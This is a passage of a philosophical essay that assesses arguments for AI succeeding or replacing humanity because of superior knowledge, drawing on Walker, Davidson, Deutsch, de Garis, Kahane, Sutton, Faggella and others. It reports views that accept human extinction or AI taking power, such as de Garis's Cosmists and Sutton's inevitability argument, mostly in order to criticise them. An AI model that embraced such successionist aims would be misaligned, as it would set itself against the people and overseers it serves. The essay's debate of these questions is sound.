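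Philosophers disagree about where to look for better evidence. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from behaviour. They argue that a system like ChatGPT answers questions, that answering questions requires knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief. They conclude that such systems have full-blown minds. Critics can object to the first step, because the dispute is about whether the system really answers a question or only produces text that serves as an answer.

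Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz look inside the models instead. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish three grades of understanding. A model reaches the highest when it stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact internal mechanism that connects them. This is close to the difference between Alice, who memorised a table of falling stones, and Beth, who knew the law behind it. Beckmann and Queloz also find that models use such mechanisms alongside much cruder ones. A model might therefore understand one part of a proof and produce another by rote, and its output could look equally good in both.

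This seems the most plausible description of the systems of 2026. Blind search can't explain their results, and Sauer's example is hard to explain without some grasp of how distant parts of mathematics connect. The 17-million-line proof alone can't establish how far that grasp extends through it. None of this evidence bears on whether the models are conscious, which, according to the previous section, matters for what their understanding would be worth.

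### What two people added to a machine's proof

Humans have already worked through and understood some of the AI results, including one from computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. For the list −7, 2, 5, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists long assumed that no method could get the exponent below 2. They also assumed that no method for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places could get the exponent below 3. They used these two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

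An internal Anthropic model found a proof that both assumptions are false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which brings the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

These improvements have no practical use. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than n², and the extra work in a complicated method could easily cancel that saving. The result is interesting because a barrier people had believed in for decades doesn't exist, and they want to know why.

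The model had already found the main truth, and Lean could in principle have checked it. But to simplify or strengthen a proof, one has to see which steps are unnecessary or where the argument is looser than it needs to be. Someone who had only memorised the model's proof could do neither. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore seem to have added understanding, first their own and then that of the specialists who read their work, and with it some further truth.

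This work may not always need people. The Riemann code has already shrunk from 17 million lines to 300,000, and to 76,000 in its most compressed form, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Shorter code can be harder to read, but companies could train models to look for proofs that are clear as well as correct.

Mathematicians increasingly say that the value lies in digestion. Terence Tao, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), wants the profession to care less about who solves a problem first and more about giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of Quanta Magazine, puts more weight on the search itself. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Cepelewicz complains that AI models skip to the end of what used to be interesting journeys, on which people found new tools and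 questions. But tools and questions are valuable mostly for the understanding they lead to, so this complaint is also largely an argument for understanding.

Two of Alpöge's earlier results with AI illustrate the difference. In July he presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim. It showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem in the wrong way, and they quickly understood it. His major advance on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of +1s and −1s with a special kind of balance, followed a month later, but nothing in it showed how anyone had arrived at it. The two count equally as solved problems, but only the first quickly gave people the understanding that Ross valued. The advocate of replacement who cites 372 problems, or 2,616, is counting findings, but the value that premise 1 describes belongs mainly to understanding.

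### Knowledge outside mathematics

AI can discover mathematics faster than humans, and over a wider range. But mathematics is also the subject that suits it best, because it can check its own proofs immediately and repeatedly with software such as Lean. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding.

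That wouldn't refute premise 2, which is about what advanced AI can come to know. A successor with laboratories could run experiments, and it would probably choose them better than people do. But it couldn't hurry all of them. Finding out how many patients are alive five years after a treatment takes five years, however clever the designer of the trial. So an AI's lead may grow more slowly in the empirical sciences than it did in mathematics, though there is no good reason to think humans would keep up.

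Knowing what a human life is like from within is a different matter. In Frank Jackson's 1982 example, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. David Lewis replied that she gains no new fact, only new abilities, such as imagining red. On either account, she lacked something her books couldn't give her.

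An AI that has read millions of descriptions of grief, hunger and falling in love may be in Mary's position. More reading won't help if it has no experiences, and any experiences it does have may be so unlike ours that it still doesn't know what grief is like. No theorem bears on this, so the results of 2026 give no reason to think that AI knows more than we do here, or knows anything at all. An advocate can fairly answer that humans would be just as ignorant of a conscious machine's inner life, and that a successor could be far ahead on everything else. Premise 2 can still hold if it is only about the total amount of knowledge. But it can't mean that the successor would know everything humans know and more, because nobody has shown that a machine can know what it is like to be one of us.

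## Walker's proposal to build better philosophers

Some truths may be beyond any human, however long they study. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002), Mark Walker suggests that philosophers who can't answer their own questions should consider creating beings who can. He had been working on the idea for years, and his 1994 doctoral thesis was titled *Becoming Gods*.

According to Walker, philosophy from Plato to Hegel has traditionally aimed at complete knowledge in the form of a final theory. This aim made more sense when people believed that God had put something divine into the human mind. If our minds instead evolved from those of apelike ancestors through random mutation and natural selection, we have little reason to expect them to grasp all of reality.

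Philosophers have usually reacted to this gap between aim and ability in one of three ways. Some deny that the gap exists. Hegel thought humans had already reached absolute knowledge, and Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a way of thinking radically unlike ours makes no sense. Others lower the aim. Hilary Putnam proposed a moratorium on the grandest questions, although he allowed that philosophers might reopen them in another millennium. Thomas Nagel keeps pursuing the original aim, knowing that we will achieve very little of it.

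Walker would change the philosophers rather than have us abandon philosophy. His slogan is that "philosophy ought to abandon us". He calls this view inflationism, and the beings he has in mind would be as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes.

### How to make one

Plato recommended breeding the best people with each other, and Walker calculates that there has been time for about 75 generations of this since. Genetic engineering would be quicker. A great ape with a human-sized body would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, while ours are about 1,300. Walker imagines a primate with a 2,200-cubic-centimetre brain, *Homo bigheadus*, and hypothesizes that it would exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed chimpanzees.

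The figure of 2,200 cubic centimetres fits if the absolute difference in volume matters, since each step adds 900. But a human brain is 3.25 times the size of the ape's, and multiplying by 3.25 again would give more than 4,200 cubic centimetres. Walker admits that nobody has a scale for comparing intelligence across species, and that the quality of a brain may matter more than its size. His hypothesis is therefore a guess, though people could test it on rats first.

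The remaining method is to build computers, and here Walker reports a forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec starts with 0.02 grams of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement in about a million parts of the image, ten times a second. Experiments in robot vision suggested that a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions per second) to do the same job. The whole brain is 75,000 times heavier, so matching it would take

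1,000 × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS,

which Moravec rounds up to 100 million. He expected robots with this much power to be on sale around 2040, and artificial scientists to have made most of the discoveries known to science in 2050.

The calculation assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina. It also assumes that enough computing power produces intelligence, but a fast computer with the wrong program isn't intelligent. Walker doesn't defend Moravec's numbers and asks only that philosophers take the possibility seriously, which would be hard to refuse after the AI proofs of 2026.

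### Truths we can't even consider

The sceptics philosophy students usually meet doubt whether we can justify our beliefs. Walker gives the example of two theories. Under H1, the universe began with a big bang, and under H2, it has always been more or less as it is now. The evidence favours H1, but a demon might have planted the radiation that seems to be left over from the big bang. Such a sceptic thinks we may have picked the wrong theory, but agrees that we understand both.

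Walker is more interested in what he calls "noetic" scepticism, doubt about whether we can form the right theory in the first place. Suppose the true theory is H3 rather than H1 or H2, and H3 posits a billion billion billion billion billion billion initial conditions, each of which takes at least that many bits to describe. No human could conceive of such a theory, so nobody would get as far as asking whether the evidence supports it. Walker claims only that we can't rule out this possibility.

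H3 is too big to be a good example for Walker's purposes. It has 10⁵⁴ initial conditions and would take at least 10¹⁰⁸ bits to write down. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a being that stored a bit on every atom still couldn't hold it. Walker might answer that our physics could be mistaken, as he does when discussing the limits Anders Sandberg derived from the speed of light for a brain the size of Jupiter. But a smaller theory that a large machine could take in and no person could would serve him better.

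Even then, H3 would differ from our theories mainly in length. In *The Fabric of Reality*, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch points out that nobody could memorise every recorded observation of the planets, yet many astronomers understand how planets move, because one fairly simple theory covers all the observations. If the initial conditions in H3 follow a pattern, a human might understand it. If they don't, a being that held the whole list would be like Alice with her table of falling stones, and would understand very little that we don't.

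The philosopher Émile Torres, an early supporter of Walker's proposal, offers a better illustration. In *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, Torres (2014) distinguishes questions someone can ask but not answer from questions they can't even ask. A dog can't wonder what a stock market is. It can't acquire the concept, however long the explanation, and it doesn't know that it is missing anything.

Since we accept such limits for every other animal, it would be surprising if we had none. In *The rise of God-like beings*, a later essay for the magazine IAI, Walker argues that noetic scepticism makes sense even if there is no God who knows what we don't. Walker compares us to chimpanzees, who would be just as unable to grasp some truths if humans had never existed. In the same way, our own limits don't depend on the existence of a being who knows more than we do.

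### Davidson and the one-way translation

Davidson's argument is the main obstacle to Walker's proposal because, if it succeeds, talk of thoughts beyond our reach is meaningless. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) starts from the popular idea that different people may organise the world with entirely different concepts. Davidson connects concepts with language, so that people have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate their languages into each other.

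He then asks what could make us think that some alien noises were a language if we couldn't translate them. We would have to suppose that most of what the aliens said was true. But Davidson thinks we have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. So we can't make sense of a language that is "largely true but not translatable". Davidson also considers languages that we could translate only in part. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, and we can recognise a disagreement only against that shared background. So we could never have grounds to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

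Walker's reply begins with Davidson's bracketed remark, "I shall neglect possible asymmetries." Our language and another could be related in four ways.

| Ours into theirs | Theirs into ours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | English and German |
| Yes | No | Us and a superintelligent being |
| No | Yes | Us and a five-year-old |
| No | No | Two wholly alien languages |

Davidson argues against the last possibility and concludes that every case is like the first. He passes over the two cases that matter to Walker, in which translation works in only one direction. An adult can say everything a five-year-old says, but the five-year-old has no words for much of what adults say. The same might be true of superintelligent beings and us. To show that the idea of a different scheme is incoherent, Davidson needs to rule out this case as well.

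He does have the materials for an answer. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and that a Saturnian tells us it can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have only the Saturnian's word that it was translating anything, and we might begin to doubt whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. An AI that told us in perfect English about thoughts that English can't express would raise the same doubt.

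But we would not have to rely on what the AI told us. A five-year-old who can't follow her parents' conversation about mortgages can still notice that they bought a house afterward. If a group of AIs exchanged signals that no human could decode and then built machines that worked, we would have good evidence that the signals carried information. We would find it much harder to tell whether humans could never learn the code or had not learned it yet.

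In a second reply, Walker grants Davidson's conclusion that people can translate every language into every other. Vervet monkeys in East Africa have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees at the leopard call, look up or run into bushes at the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and search the grass at the snake call. The calls carry information, but no monkey could use them to translate quantum physics, so by Davidson's standard they are not a language. Walker calls them a "protolanguage".

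If there is a form of communication below language, there may be another above it. Walker calls this a "hyperlanguage" and says it would stand to language as language stands to the monkeys' calls. Davidson's argument can't exclude it, because the argument is only about languages. Walker imagines creatures with brains the size of a football stadium who hear the argument and agree that we can translate any language they speak, but add that they use language only when they talk to us.

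Walker notices a consequence of this reply. If only sentences can be true, what these creatures express in their hyperlanguage is not true either, and he wonders whether they would seek "Hypertruth" instead. Nobody can know what isn't true, so a mind that had moved beyond truth would no longer have knowledge. Someone who wants a successor because knowledge is valuable would then need a new argument for the value of whatever the successor had.

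Walker may not need hyperlanguages anyway. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes a child who watches a game of chess in which one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king is and how every piece moves, so she has all the concepts in the explanation, but she can't follow it and never will. Edward uses the case to show that a truth can be expressible in our own words and still be beyond our understanding. This doesn't challenge Davidson's view of translation, and it is enough for noetic scepticism.

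### Are we really like the monkeys?

The comparison with monkeys is weaker than the comparison with the chess child. The vervets have three alarm calls for three kinds of predator, and they can't use them to ask what a fourth call means. Humans add to their language all the time. Nobody in 1600 could have stated quantum mechanics, but people have since invented the mathematics, taught it to each other and written it down, and they now use computers for calculations too long to do by hand. The step from a fixed set of signals to a language that speakers can extend without limit may happen only once. If so, a more intelligent being would have a better language than ours, but the difference would be smaller than the one between our language and the vervets' calls.

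Deutsch goes further, arguing that humans are "universal explainers" who can understand anything anyone can understand. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he divides the argument into hardware and software. A human brain can run any program that any computer can, apart from limits on speed and memory, which we can remove by adding hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that aliens might grasp something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if understanding it required a special part of the brain, that part would be a kind of computer, and we could build one and attach it to our own brains.

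Patel asks whether adults who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could also learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch says that they could, unless they have brain damage, but that they might first have to learn a whole culture, as someone from a prehistoric society would.

The hardware half of this argument proves less than it seems to. Deutsch guesses that one could put a human mind into an ape by changing its brain neuron by neuron, since he thinks apes have enough memory. In that sense apes could understand quantum mechanics too. But no ape does, and being able to rebuild its brain doesn't remove the limits it has now. If people need new brain parts to understand a theory, they can't understand it as they are, which is what Walker suspected. Deutsch and Walker would also recommend similar remedies.

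So Deutsch has to rely on his claim about software, that people already have a way of thinking that can produce any explanation, given time and memory. He argues that anyone who says a problem is insoluble must explain why, because otherwise one could say the same about any problem. This is a fair demand of someone who declares that humans will never understand consciousness. It has less force against Walker, who says only that human understanding may have limits and can point to every other species as a reason to suspect them. Deutsch would reply that other species don't create explanations at all, so their failures aren't evidence about a species that does. Neither has decisive evidence, since nobody can give an example of a thought that humans can't have.

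Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, object that limits of speed and memory can become limits on what we understand. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One commenter answers that Einstein could take the important results back into his head and reason with them, which isn't always possible.

If the losing side has 30 legal replies at each turn, a forced mate in four has at most 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines, and the chess child, with patience and a notebook, could check them one at a time. She would then know that the mate was forced, but she still might not see why, because that requires holding the main threats in mind together. Writing and computers have extended what humans can check far more than what one person can hold in mind. Walker's worry therefore remains even if his comparison with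 monkeys fails.

### What Walker leaves open

Even if Walker is right about our limits, his conclusion is conditional. If we want complete knowledge and can't reach it ourselves, we have to create minds that can. He says the question of whether we ought to do so "looms large", but he doesn't try to answer it. He also admits that creating such beings could lead to human extinction, since they might turn on us.

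Walker is nearly as worried about prohibition. A ban would have to cover laboratories worldwide, and he fears that enforcing it might take a regime worse than the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If the law limited computers to a tenth of Moravec's figure, ten graduate students could link ten of them together to reach the full figure. He ends the paper by urging philosophers to take up these questions quickly.

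In the IAI essay, the choice has become an "über crisis", and two of the four technologies Walker lists, brain-growing drugs and implants, would change people who already exist. He does take a side elsewhere. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes him defending the view that we "can and ought to" use technology to improve human biology, and reports his argument that this is civilisation's best bet for survival. This argument for changing people to avoid disaster does not support accepting disaster for the sake of knowledge.

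Torres, whose later work is on the ethics of human extinction, makes a bolder recommendation to philosophers than Walker does. In *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020), Torres argues that most of them would do better to help bring about mind-expanding technologies than to keep working on problems no one has yet solved. Torres compares them to Ted, who wants to move a one-ton boulder. Ted lifts weights for years and still can't move it. If he had spent the time building a mechanical exoskeleton, he could have moved it easily.

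Ted is still there at the end of this story, and he moves the boulder himself. If he had only wanted it out of the way, he could have hired somebody with a crane. The replacement argument requires philosophers to want knowledge in that way, without caring who has it. "Philosophy" comes from the Greek for love of wisdom, which could mean wanting someone to have knowledge or wanting to have it ourselves.

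The history of philosophy suggests that philosophers mostly want us to know the truth, not just for someone to know it. Aquinas and Descartes believed in a God who already knew everything, yet they spent their lives trying to understand things for themselves. If they had only wanted someone to know the truth, their wish would already have been satisfied. An atheist can imagine a civilisation in a distant galaxy that found the final theory long ago and will never contact us. Hardly any philosopher who learned of it would feel that there was no more work to do.

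A successionist can reply that the value of knowledge doesn't depend on what philosophers wish for. If so, the ambitions of philosophy don't support replacement, and the successionist has to rely on premise 1. A more promising reply is that "we" can include our descendants. Walker writes of our "transcendent children", and Torres in 2014 put "we" in quotation marks to cover both us and our posthuman offspring. Teachers are often glad when a student solves a problem that defeated them, so we might also be glad if our machines solved problems that defeated us.

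But a teacher whose student has found the answer usually wants to hear it too. Superintelligent beings could probably tell us part of what they knew, as adults can tell a five-year-old that the Earth goes round the Sun without teaching her the equations. People who lived alongside such beings might understand far more than any human does now, but we would learn nothing from the beings if they replaced us.

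## De Garis's Cosmists and the "worthy successor"

Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper, predicted that people would go to war over whether to build minds far greater than their own, a question Walker didn't answer. He calls such minds "artilects" (artificial intellects) and expects humanity to split into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects even though the artilects might wipe us out. Terrans want to stop them. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a machine, and would fight both.

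The Terrans argue mainly that artilects might come to see humans as pests and could easily exterminate them. They also call the Cosmists selfish, because building an artilect risks everyone's life. De Garis thinks the Terrans would strike first, while they still could, and would accept killing a few million Cosmists to save billions of people. He puts the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, in the First World War at 20 million and in the Second at 50 to 100 million, and extrapolates from these figures to a war late this century that kills billions. Three wars are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

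De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments.

| Argument | Content | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The "big picture" | Human concerns look pathetic beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, which artilects could understand, explore and control | A reason to want artilects, partly about knowledge |
| Scientific religion | Cosmism would give people who reject traditional religion a source of awe | A reason, about what believers would feel |
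| Building gods | Humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone to a higher form of being | A reason, if we have such a destiny |
| Human striving | People are curious by nature, so they will build artilects | A prediction, based on the desire to know |
| Economic momentum | Nobody will be able to stop what has become the world's largest industry | A prediction |
| Military momentum | Neither China nor the United States can let the other get ahead | A prediction |

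Only the arguments from the "big picture" and human striving concern knowledge, and the one from striving ends with De Garis's prediction that artilects are inevitable because people will choose to build them. That doesn't show that people should build them, just as someone in 1938 could have predicted a war in Europe without thinking that anybody ought to start one. The same is true of the economic and military arguments, which may well be correct about what companies and governments will do.

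Votes at de Garis's own talks also cast doubt on his claim that refusing to build artilects would go against human nature. He usually ends his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would decide to wipe us out. The result is usually somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60.

These votes are weak evidence of public opinion. De Garis doesn't report how many people voted, and those who go to a talk about godlike machines are probably keener on them than most people are. They also vote just after hearing him speak. He says that most people, like himself, are highly ambivalent, which a yes-or-no vote can't show.

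A bigger problem is that his question combines a forecast with a value judgement. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can vote yes without being willing to trade humanity for an artilect, and someone who values artilects above people can vote no because they dread the war. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is manageable and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks it isn't, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. If de Garis's audiences resemble these guests, many of his Cosmists are just optimistic about the risk. True successionists disagree with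 both LeCun and Yampolskiy about whether human extinction is acceptable, which no forecast could settle.

### A trillion trillion times faster

De Garis expects artilects to have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than ours. He gets this figure by comparing processing speeds. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives

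10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

He imagines the machine as a handheld object that stores one bit on each of its roughly 10²⁴ atoms and can switch each atom 10¹⁵ times a second. This comes to 10³⁹ switches a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. The machine would then be 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain, and one the size of an asteroid would be 10³⁶ times as fast. He expected engineers to be storing one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such handheld device exists.

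Even if the speeds were right, they would measure how quickly a machine can change its bits, not how much it knows. A machine that only counted upwards could reach 10⁴⁰ bits a second without learning anything. De Garis acknowledges that speed is not enough when he says that the supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's speed but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thinks neuroscience would have to supply the missing principles, so his figure is at most an upper limit on what an artilect could do with them.

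More speed would hardly help with some problems. Suppose two machines look for a proof by trying every possible text in an alphabet of 100 symbols. De Garis's machine would be 10²⁴ times faster than one running at brain speed, but since 100¹² = 10²⁴, it could only get through texts 12 characters longer in the same time. No blind search could have found the AI proofs of 2026, so they are much better evidence for premise 2 than any count of bits.

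### Does a vast universe make us unimportant?

The "big picture" argument begins with the contrast between a human life of 80 years and a universe billions of years old. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane asks why this contrast should make us unimportant.

The size of the universe doesn't make our lives less valuable. Pain is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one. Kahane quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, and adds that few people would prefer an immense dung heap to a diamond.

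But Kahane distinguishes being significant from being valuable. He calls something significant if it has or brings about enough value to deserve attention, and whether it does depends on what else of value is in view. An accident that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. When we think of the whole universe, we seem to compete for attention with everything else in it, and seem bound to lose.

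Kahane answers that the universe is almost entirely empty. It doesn't matter in itself if a lifeless planet explodes, so only other things of value can reduce our significance. If Earth has the only minds in the universe, then minds on Earth may have all the value there is, and humans probably have most of it. In that case we are of immense cosmic significance, however small we are. If the universe is full of other civilisations, we matter much less from a cosmic point of view, especially if their achievements make our best ones look trivial. Nobody yet knows which is true. De Garis's appeal to a trillion trillion stars therefore can't show that human concerns are pathetic unless there is life around those stars.

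A Cosmist could reply that the stars are worth understanding even if nobody lives there. Kahane considers a similar suggestion about beauty, that if every canyon on every planet has a tiny value of its own, the total might far exceed the value of all life on Earth. He finds this absurd, since the number of canyons would then have to make us feel insignificant. He adds that if canyons do have such value, and only we can appreciate them, we matter even more. Likewise, a universe full of undiscovered truths makes the only beings who can know them more important.

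Kahane was thinking of aliens, but his reasoning also applies to artilects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a value of 100 and nothing else has any, so humanity holds 100 per cent of all value. If Cosmists build conscious artilects with a value of 9,900, humanity's share falls to 1 per cent. Human concerns might then look small from a cosmic point of view, but only because the Cosmists had built the artilects.

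Humanity's smaller share of the total wouldn't justify replacement. Humanity would still have a value of 100, so killing everyone could be justified only if the artilects gained more than 100 from our absence. This is the inequality K₁ − K₂ > H again, which doesn't depend on that share.

If the artilects had no experiences, the result could be much worse. The philosopher Iskra Fileva, in an essay for the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), calls conscious life the source of all mattering. On her view, unconscious artilects would add nothing to the total, and if they replaced us, the total would fall from 100 to zero. Nothing would matter any more unless there were conscious minds elsewhere.

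Successionists can use part of Kahane's essay, though. He thinks it is good that beings like us exist, but not especially important that they are human, since evolution could have produced others as good or better. He adds that now that we exist, we aren't easily replaceable if life is rare. A conscious successor could make us easier to replace, because minds would no longer be rare. So his argument supports preserving minds in general more than humanity in particular. His case for preserving humanity is strongest before a successor exists, when a mistake about whether machines are conscious could leave the universe with nothing of value.

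### Sutton on accepting succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argues in four steps that succession is inevitable:

1. Humanity has no unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
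3. They won't stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that humans will be succeeded by AI or by "augmented humans", whose abilities AI has increased. The fourth step fits the rise of humans over other animals better than human history, in which the cleverest people have seldom been in charge. Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will have power. People could lose power and go on living. The augmented humans would be more like de Garis's Cyborgs than a replacement for humans.

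Sutton accepts that an inevitable succession could still turn out badly, so he gives separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligent machines would show we had finally succeeded. Parents already make intelligent beings without understanding how their children's minds work, but Sutton thinks we would understand the intelligence we designed.

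Current AI gives little support to this hope. Companies train their models on huge amounts of data, and researchers such as Beckmann and Queloz then have to study the models to find out what mechanisms have developed inside them. It therefore seems possible to build a successor without understanding intelligence very well. If the achievement is that humans finally understand themselves, it's a strange reason to accept human extinction, since that understanding would be lost to the people it was meant for.

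Sutton also describes AI as one of four great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing things by design. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) said that we should meet this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But a stage isn't good just because it comes next. For example, the Sun will probably swallow the Earth in several billion years, and we have no reason to be proud of that.

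Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements or to be horrified by them. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Patel would also want to know what kind of change was coming before agreeing to it, since a Russian fed up with the tsar could still have had doubts about the Bolsheviks.

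Sutton answers that he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. He also says that change should be voluntary, not imposed, but this is hard to reconcile with his first step. If people don't agree on how to run the world, some of them will refuse to be succeeded. Someone would then have to either impose succession on them or leave them alone, in which case they wouldn't be replaced.

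Some of Sutton's other remarks point towards humans and AIs living together. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that it might sometimes be right to regard them as citizens. AIs could become citizens without replacing humans.

### What would make a successor worthy?

Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, wants only a "worthy successor" AI to take over. He has defined this as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. In his talk there, reported by Vox, he emphasised consciousness. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked why we should object if AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss that we can't imagine.

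Knowledge isn't one of Faggella's criteria. Intelligence helps a mind gain knowledge, but a brilliant newborn still knows very little. In the torch comparison, knowledge would be useful mainly because a machine that understood physics and engineering could spread consciousness through space. Someone who wants AI to replace humanity because of what it would know therefore can't rely on Faggella's argument alone.

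His definition also moves too quickly from capability to moral value. A bacterium that can survive radiation that would kill any human doesn't matter more than we do. Even if an AI were better than humanity at every task and harder to destroy, we would still need to find out whether it was conscious and what its experiences were like.

Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) sets more detailed conditions by contrasting two stories. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art we couldn't follow, and debate scientific and philosophical questions far beyond us. Humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, which he would call a catastrophe or "basically fine"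 depending on its features.

The first feature is consciousness. He thinks a future without it might be a total loss. The second is individuality. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many individuals rather than a single hive mind. The third is a set of interests including art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He warns that an AI built ruthlessly for one goal might lack some of these because it would have no use for them. Human music, for example, seems to be a by-product of how our brains happen to work.

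The paperclip maker is a good test of the replacement argument. It would study physics to make better paperclips, and it might eventually know more physics than all human physicists combined. Premise 2 would then be true of it, but Alexander still considers its victory a disaster. It has no curiosity and doesn't experience what it learns. Ross might have agreed, since he thought a piece of knowledge was better than a pleasure only if it partly fulfilled a desire to know.

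Individuality doesn't seem to matter for knowledge. One enormous mind could know as much as a billion separate ones, without spending time passing knowledge between them. If we would still prefer the billion, it must be for other reasons, such as the friendships and arguments they could have with each other. Humans already have these goods, so we have to weigh them when we assess premise 4.

Alexander doubts that humans could avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. Now the human adds nothing. He expects the same to happen with AI in general, and that by the time people could merge with it, they would only slow it down. He would also fight a successor that came to take the Earth by force, however admirable it was otherwise,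 just as he would fight an alien fleet.

### A humanist reply

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox report, replies to Faggella that there is no cosmic point of view from which one species is worth more than another. Samuel argues that something can only be valuable to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

This is close to a view held by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Kahane rejects. Even if things are good or bad only for someone, we can still compare how much good and bad there is for everyone. A conscious successor would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it. So Samuel's reply doesn't refute Faggella, but it does count against replacing us with a successor that has no experiences, because its knowledge wouldn't be valuable to anybody once we were gone.

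Samuel also criticizes humanists, many of whom respond to successionism by listing fixed traits that make humans special. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo calls on people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel reads this type of reply as allowing technology that cures diseases but not technology that augments the species. But humans have always changed, and even our jaws changed shape after we took up farming. Samuel thinks humanists have to say what they want humanity to become, or only the successionists will have an answer.

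This demand is fair, but a humanist can meet part of it without a complete plan. A person may not know what she wants to be like in thirty years and still be sure she wants to be alive. Unlike replacement, gradual change also lets people judge each step and stop if they dislike where it leads.

### Are AIs our descendants?

One researcher at the symposium told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because companies have trained AI on human writing, so the human spirit would live on in it. The economist Robin Hanson has a more careful version of this idea. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias in July 2026, sets out his view that AIs are literally our descendants.

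Hanson starts with evolved creatures' habit of being wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even different ones. He defines descendants by a general theory of selection that doesn't mention DNA. A thing's descendants are the similar things it tends to cause in the future, if these have the same tendency. A novelist's descendants include her books and the writers who imitate them. Pebbles that you kick into other pebbles, knocking them in the same direction, are technically your descendants too, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop.

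AIs do much better than pebbles by this standard. They already inherit nearly everything in our culture that they can, and Hanson expects this ability to grow. If so, much of what humans know could outlast us. This is a reason to prefer replacement by AI to, say, extinction by an asteroid that leaves nothing behind.

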